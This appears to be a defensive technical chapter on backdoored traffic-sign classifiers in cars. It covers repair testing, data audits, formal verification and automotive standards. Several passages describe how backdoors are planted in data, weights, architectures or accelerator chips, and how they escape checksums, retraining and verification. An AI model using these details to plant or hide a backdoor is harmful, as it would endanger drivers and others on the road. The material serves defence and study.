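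A tester can physically test a repair on the sister models, whose triggers the tester can print. The tester puts the trigger on real signs, in more than one size and position, and drives past in sun, under cloud, at dusk and with headlights on. The tester should also record every sign without the trigger, because a sign that the network misreads anyway can't be used to tell whether the backdoor remains.

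The statistical bound matters even more here because neighbouring frames of a video are almost the same picture, so each approach to a sign is closer to one trial than to several hundred. If a repaired detector made no errors in 11,800 frames, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.025 percent if the frames were independent, but about 15 percent if each of the 19 videos counted as one trial.

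The tester also has to run the unrepaired sister model on the same recordings. Suppose the trigger fools the unrepaired model on 90 of 100 approaches in daylight but only 4 of 100 at dusk, because the sticker is too dark to see. If the repaired model has no failures in either condition, only the daylight result is good evidence that the repair worked, since the trigger hardly worked at dusk even without the repair. To test the repair at dusk, the tester needs a brighter sticker or more light.

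## Deciding whether to repair, replace or restrict the model

After the tests, the carmaker can repair the network again, train a new one, reject the supplier's model, or use the repaired network with limits on what it may decide alone. It can also combine these choices, for example by using a restricted network while it trains the replacement.

### What speaks for each choice

Another round of repair is the quickest choice, since most methods take minutes or hours on a sign classifier. It makes sense if the tests point to a specific cause for the remaining problem. If the repair disabled every patch trigger but left the blended triggers working, a method that handles blended triggers better may help. If accuracy fell in three rare classes, more clean pictures of those signs may restore it. Without such a cause, a second round will probably reduce accuracy further for little gain.

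Each round also needs newly planted triggers for a fair test, so it is best to fix the number of rounds before starting.

Training from scratch replaces the supplier's weights with random ones, which removes every backdoor stored in the old weights. The usual obstacle is a lack of data. The test by Zhu and colleagues showed that 4,000 pictures are too few to train a good sign classifier from scratch, although 2,000 are enough to repair one.

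The new data also needs an audit, or the carmaker may train a new backdoor into the new network. The auditor traces each batch of pictures to the people who took and labelled it, counts how often each sign appears with each background, and checks a random sample of labels by hand. If an attacker has mislabelled 1 percent of the pictures, a sample of 300 has about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of missing all of them. If the attacker has mislabelled 0.1 percent, the sample has to be ten times as large to keep the same chance. Checking labels doesn't help against attacks that leave the labels correct, so tracing where the data came from matters more than sampling the labels.

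Whether to reject the model depends more on the supplier than on the test results. Good grounds for rejection are a reconstructed trigger that looks deliberate, a component of the network that nobody can explain, or a supplier who won't say where the training data came from. The supplier matters because no test result can fully replace trust in whoever trained the network. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a backdoor that lets a malicious trainer compute much stronger adversarial examples than anyone else can. In cryptography, "statistically" undetectable means that even someone with unlimited computing power couldn't tell the backdoored network from a clean one. Rejection helps only if the replacement has a better-documented history, since the carmaker would be giving up a network it has tested for one it hasn't.

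The last choice is to use the network with an independent check:

- A runtime monitor is a program that watches the network while the car drives. It might flag unusual activations, or compare the output with that of a second classifier trained on other data.
- A second sensor helps most with object detectors. Radar can still register a car that the camera's detector misses, but it can't read the print on a sign. A second camera that feeds the same network adds little, because the network's backdoor responds to both.
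- A map can list permanent signs and the course of the lanes, but probably not this morning's roadworks.

For all three, the carmaker needs to test the combined system on pictures with triggers and count how often the check catches the error. It also needs to count false alarms on ordinary roads, because braking or handing over to the driver for no reason is also dangerous.

### A repair that costs two points

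In an example with invented figures, repairing a sign classifier lowers its clean accuracy from 97 to 95 percent. The same repair lowers the average attack success rate (ASR) from 96 to 5 percent in ten sister models, each with a different planted backdoor.

The average attack success rate (ASR) of 5 percent across the ten repaired models could mean three different things. If the tester counted any wrong output as a success, ordinary errors could account for all of it, and the backdoors may be gone. If the tester counted only outputs of the target class, some backdoor behavior has survived. All ten models could have a weak remnant, or nine could have an ASR of 0.5 percent and the tenth 45.5 percent. In that last case the repair fails on one kind of backdoor, and the carmaker doesn't know whether its own network has that kind, so it should try a method suited to that backdoor or train a new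 network from scratch.

The two-point loss of accuracy needs the same scrutiny. It raises the number of misread signs from 30 to 50 in 1,000. A car may be able to cope with this if the loss is spread over all classes. But if the loss all falls on one class that makes up 4 percent of the signs, accuracy on that class drops by 2 / 0.04 = 50 points, and the carmaker shouldn't accept the repair.

Suppose that the loss is evenly spread, that the tester counted only the target class, and that all ten models ended near 5 percent. Suppose also that a map lists 95 percent of signs correctly, lacks the rest, and overrules the camera wherever it has an entry:

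| System | Ordinary signs misread, per 1,000 | Signs with a trigger read as the target class, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 30 | 960 |
| Repaired network | 50 | 50 |
| Original network with map | 1.5 | 48 |
| Repaired network with map | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With the map, the repair causes one extra misreading per 1,000 signs instead of 20, which makes the lost accuracy much easier to accept. The last column is too optimistic, though, because it is calculated as if triggers appeared on signs at random. An attacker can look for a sign that is missing from the map. The repaired network still fails on such signs 50 times in 1,000, but the original fails 960 times, so the map cannot replace the repair.

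An attack success rate of 5 percent per car also understates the risk, because a sticker stays on the sign and many cars pass it. If each passing car were an independent trial, the sticker would have a 51 percent chance (1 − 0.95^14) of fooling at least one of the next 14 cars.

Given these figures, the carmaker could reasonably use the repaired network with the map to show a driver the speed limit while it trains a replacement on audited data. It shouldn't let the network alone decide whether a driverless car stops. If the 5 percent turned out to be ordinary errors, the case for wider use would be much stronger.

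### Backdoors outside the weights

All the repairs so far change a network's weights. Two studies put the backdoor somewhere else.

In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built a backdoor into a network's architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections to which a developer adds weights. Developers who train their own weights could still copy such a backdoor, because they often take the architecture from published code.

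Researchers compared an architectural backdoor with two backdoors stored in weights, one planted by poisoning the training data and one by editing the weights directly. When they adapted German sign classifiers to Belgian signs, the edited backdoor disappeared after one pass through the data and the poisoned one faded slowly, but the architectural one stayed. They then retrained from random weights, 50 times for each attack, on faces, German signs and CIFAR-10. This removed both weight backdoors, as expected, but the architectural backdoor survived on all three data sets, and on the faces the trigger reduced accuracy to chance. Retraining from scratch therefore does not remove an architectural backdoor if the carmaker keeps the supplier's architecture.

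The attack's trigger made the network fail, but the attacker couldn't choose in advance which wrong class it would output, because the architecture treated all classes alike. Bober-Irizar and colleagues expect that an attacker could overcome this limit with a less symmetrical design.

A backdoor in the architecture is also easier to find than one in the weights. It needs a path from the input image to the output that bypasses the trainable layers, since training could otherwise cancel it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues therefore suggest rejecting any architecture with such a path. They also suggest inspecting the architecture for unusual components, by eye or with a program that computes the range of values each component can produce. Inspection is harder when a search program designed the architecture, because such designs look irregular even without a backdoor. If the supplier claims to use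 a standard design, the carmaker can rebuild it from code it trusts, load the supplier's weights, and check that the outputs match.

In *Evil from Within* (2024), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues put the backdoor in the hardware accelerator, the chip that does the network's arithmetic. They modified a commercial accelerator design to replace 30 of a traffic-sign network's parameters during the computation. When the trigger was in the picture, the system read stop signs as right-of-way signs in 78.15 percent of cases. Accuracy on ordinary signs was about 94 percent, the same as for the unmodified network on that chip, and the computation took no longer.

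When the backdoor is in the chip, the stored model is unchanged, so a checksum of the file would match and a scan of the weights would find nothing. Retraining would leave the modified chip in place. An attacker must tamper with the chip before or during production and later load the altered parameters into cars on the road. Warnecke and colleagues consider this feasible for states and large corporations, so it is a much less likely threat than a few thousand poisoned training images.

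Warnecke and colleagues describe a check that runs many pictures through both the accelerator and a software version of the same network with the same rounding, then compares the outputs. Comparing the scores for every class should be more sensitive than comparing only the final labels, because altered parameters will often shift the scores slightly even without a trigger. A difference would show that something is wrong but not what the trigger is. The modified chip behaves normally until the attacker loads the parameters, so a comparison at the factory could find nothing, and the carmaker would have to repeat it on cars in use. Warnecke and colleagues consider inspecting the circuit itself infeasible in practice and call for trusted design and production.

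### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification against backdoors aims to prove that a network has no trigger of a certain kind. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) presents a method for trained classifiers. The user chooses a patch size, a target class and a success rate θ. The method then tries to prove that no patch of that size, stamped in the same position on every picture, makes the network assign at least a fraction θ of the pictures to the target class.

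The method works as follows:

1. Draw K pictures at random.
2. Take one position for the patch and let the pixels under it have any allowed value. For each picture, compute limits on what the network can output.
3. If these limits show that no single patch can send all K pictures to the target class, rule out the position.
4. Repeat this for every position. If none is left, count the set of pictures as safe.
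5. Draw new sets until the share of safe ones allows a conclusion.

A trigger with success rate θ would fool the model on all K pictures in a set with a probability of about θ^K. For θ = 0.9 and K = 5, this is 0.59, so if such a trigger existed, at most 41 percent of the sets could be safe. If clearly more than 41 percent are safe, the user can conclude that no such trigger exists, with a small probability of error that the user sets. In an example with a digit classifier and error probabilities of 1 percent, the method needed between 95 and 188 sets, depending on the class.

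Pham and Sun tested the verification method on 51 networks for handwritten digits, with patches of 3 × 3 pixels on greyscale pictures of 28 × 28. Most of the networks had three to five layers of 10 to 50 neurons, and the largest had 1,024 neurons per layer. Their most prominent result, verifying 455 of 510 combinations of network and target class, covers a much weaker property. It shows only that no patch makes the network misclassify *every* picture in a fixed selection of up to 100, so a trigger that works on 99 of 100 would pass.

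They tried the full statistical proof on six small networks, with a time limit of two or ten hours per class. With the best settings, it succeeded for all ten classes in three networks and for nine classes in a fourth. In another network, trained on clean data, they found two patches with success rates of at least 80 percent. These are probably natural patterns like those Tao and colleagues found.

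For a sign classifier, the method's restriction on triggers matters as much as the size of the network. A square patch can represent a sticker of another shape if it covers the sticker, but a large patch makes the computed bounds loose, and the result may be inconclusive. Triggers that cover the whole image cause the same problem. The method also cannot describe reflections well, because their position varies from image to image.

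Later work has mostly clarified why progress is hard. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that verifiers can handle small networks, but that beyond roughly 10 million parameters they run out of time or produce limits too loose to be useful. Wurm (2026) gives a theoretical reason in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. Ordinary robustness verification checks whether any small change makes the network misread one given picture, while ruling out a backdoor requires showing that no single patch works across all the pictures. Wurm proves that, when each pixel of the patch can take only certain values, the backdoor problem is one level harder in the standard hierarchy of computational problems. A verifier can't reduce it to a manageable number of robustness checks unless that hierarchy collapses, which experts think unlikely. The result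 concerns the hardest cases, so a quick proof may still be possible for a particular sign classifier.

A proof also covers only the network as the verifier modelled it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that a verified network can behave differently once deployed, because of the number format or computing environment. Its example backdoors respond to the environment instead of the picture, but their very large weights make them easy to spot. The survey adds that a compiler, which translates the network for the chip, can insert a backdoor after the proof. The carmaker therefore still has to compare the network in the car with the one it verified.

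### What road-vehicle standards require

Accidental and planted backdoors fall under different documents. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended function, covers systems that are unsafe because of performance limits or foreseeable misuse, even though nothing has broken. This includes a classifier that learned the rural background. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends to AI both ISO 21448 and the older ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems.

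For attacks, the main standard is ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). According to *Connected and Exposed* (2025), two regulations from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) make managing cybersecurity and software updates mandatory for type approval in many countries.

| Document | Issued by | Subject | Relevance to backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
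| ISO 21448 | ISO | Performance limits and foreseeable misuse | Accidental ones |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO | Safety of AI in vehicles | Mainly accidental ones |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | ISO and SAE | Cybersecurity over the vehicle's life | Planted ones |
| UN Regulation 155 | UNECE | Cybersecurity management | Planted ones |
| UN Regulation 156 | UNECE | Management of software updates | Delivery of a repaired network to cars |

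ISO/PAS 8800 has no clause devoted to data poisoning or backdoors. It covers insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and its introduction explains how it relates to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 but doesn't do so for ISO/SAE 21434. Several of its clauses do apply to a repair, including those on dataset safety analysis and on retraining, revalidation and reapproval. It also draws on ISO/IEC TR 5469, a general report on AI and functional safety that includes resilience to intentional malicious input among its six desirable properties (Zachos and Seifert, 2025, *Use of Vehicle Cyber Engineering (VCE) testbeds to develop AI Safety enhancements*). ISO now lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision, so its treatment of attacks may change.

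ISO/SAE 21434 prescribes no particular technology or solution. A carmaker can include poisoning as a threat in its risk analysis, but it must devise its own tests. The engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2025) describes the standard's requirements for verification and validation as "very high-level". A technical report, ISO/SAE TR 8477, is meant to add non-binding guidance.

Other bodies do name data poisoning as a threat. GlobalPlatform, an industry association, lists it in *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026) among the new ways to attack vehicles that use AI. The draft European standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, covers measures against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. The second applies to someone who receives a finished perception model, though the standard addresses high-risk AI systems in general, not vehicles specifically.

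It can be unclear whether a backdoor arose by accident or was planted, as when a dark background makes the model output "speed limit 20". The cautious course is to treat such a backdoor as both a safety fault and a possible attack, and to follow the documents for both.

ISO/PAS 8800 also doesn't establish whether an ASR of 5 percent is acceptable. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that the standard assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and that this hasn't happened for level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver takes over on request. The carmaker has to derive the ASR limit from how often the car relies on the sign classifier alone and what happens when the classifier is wrong.
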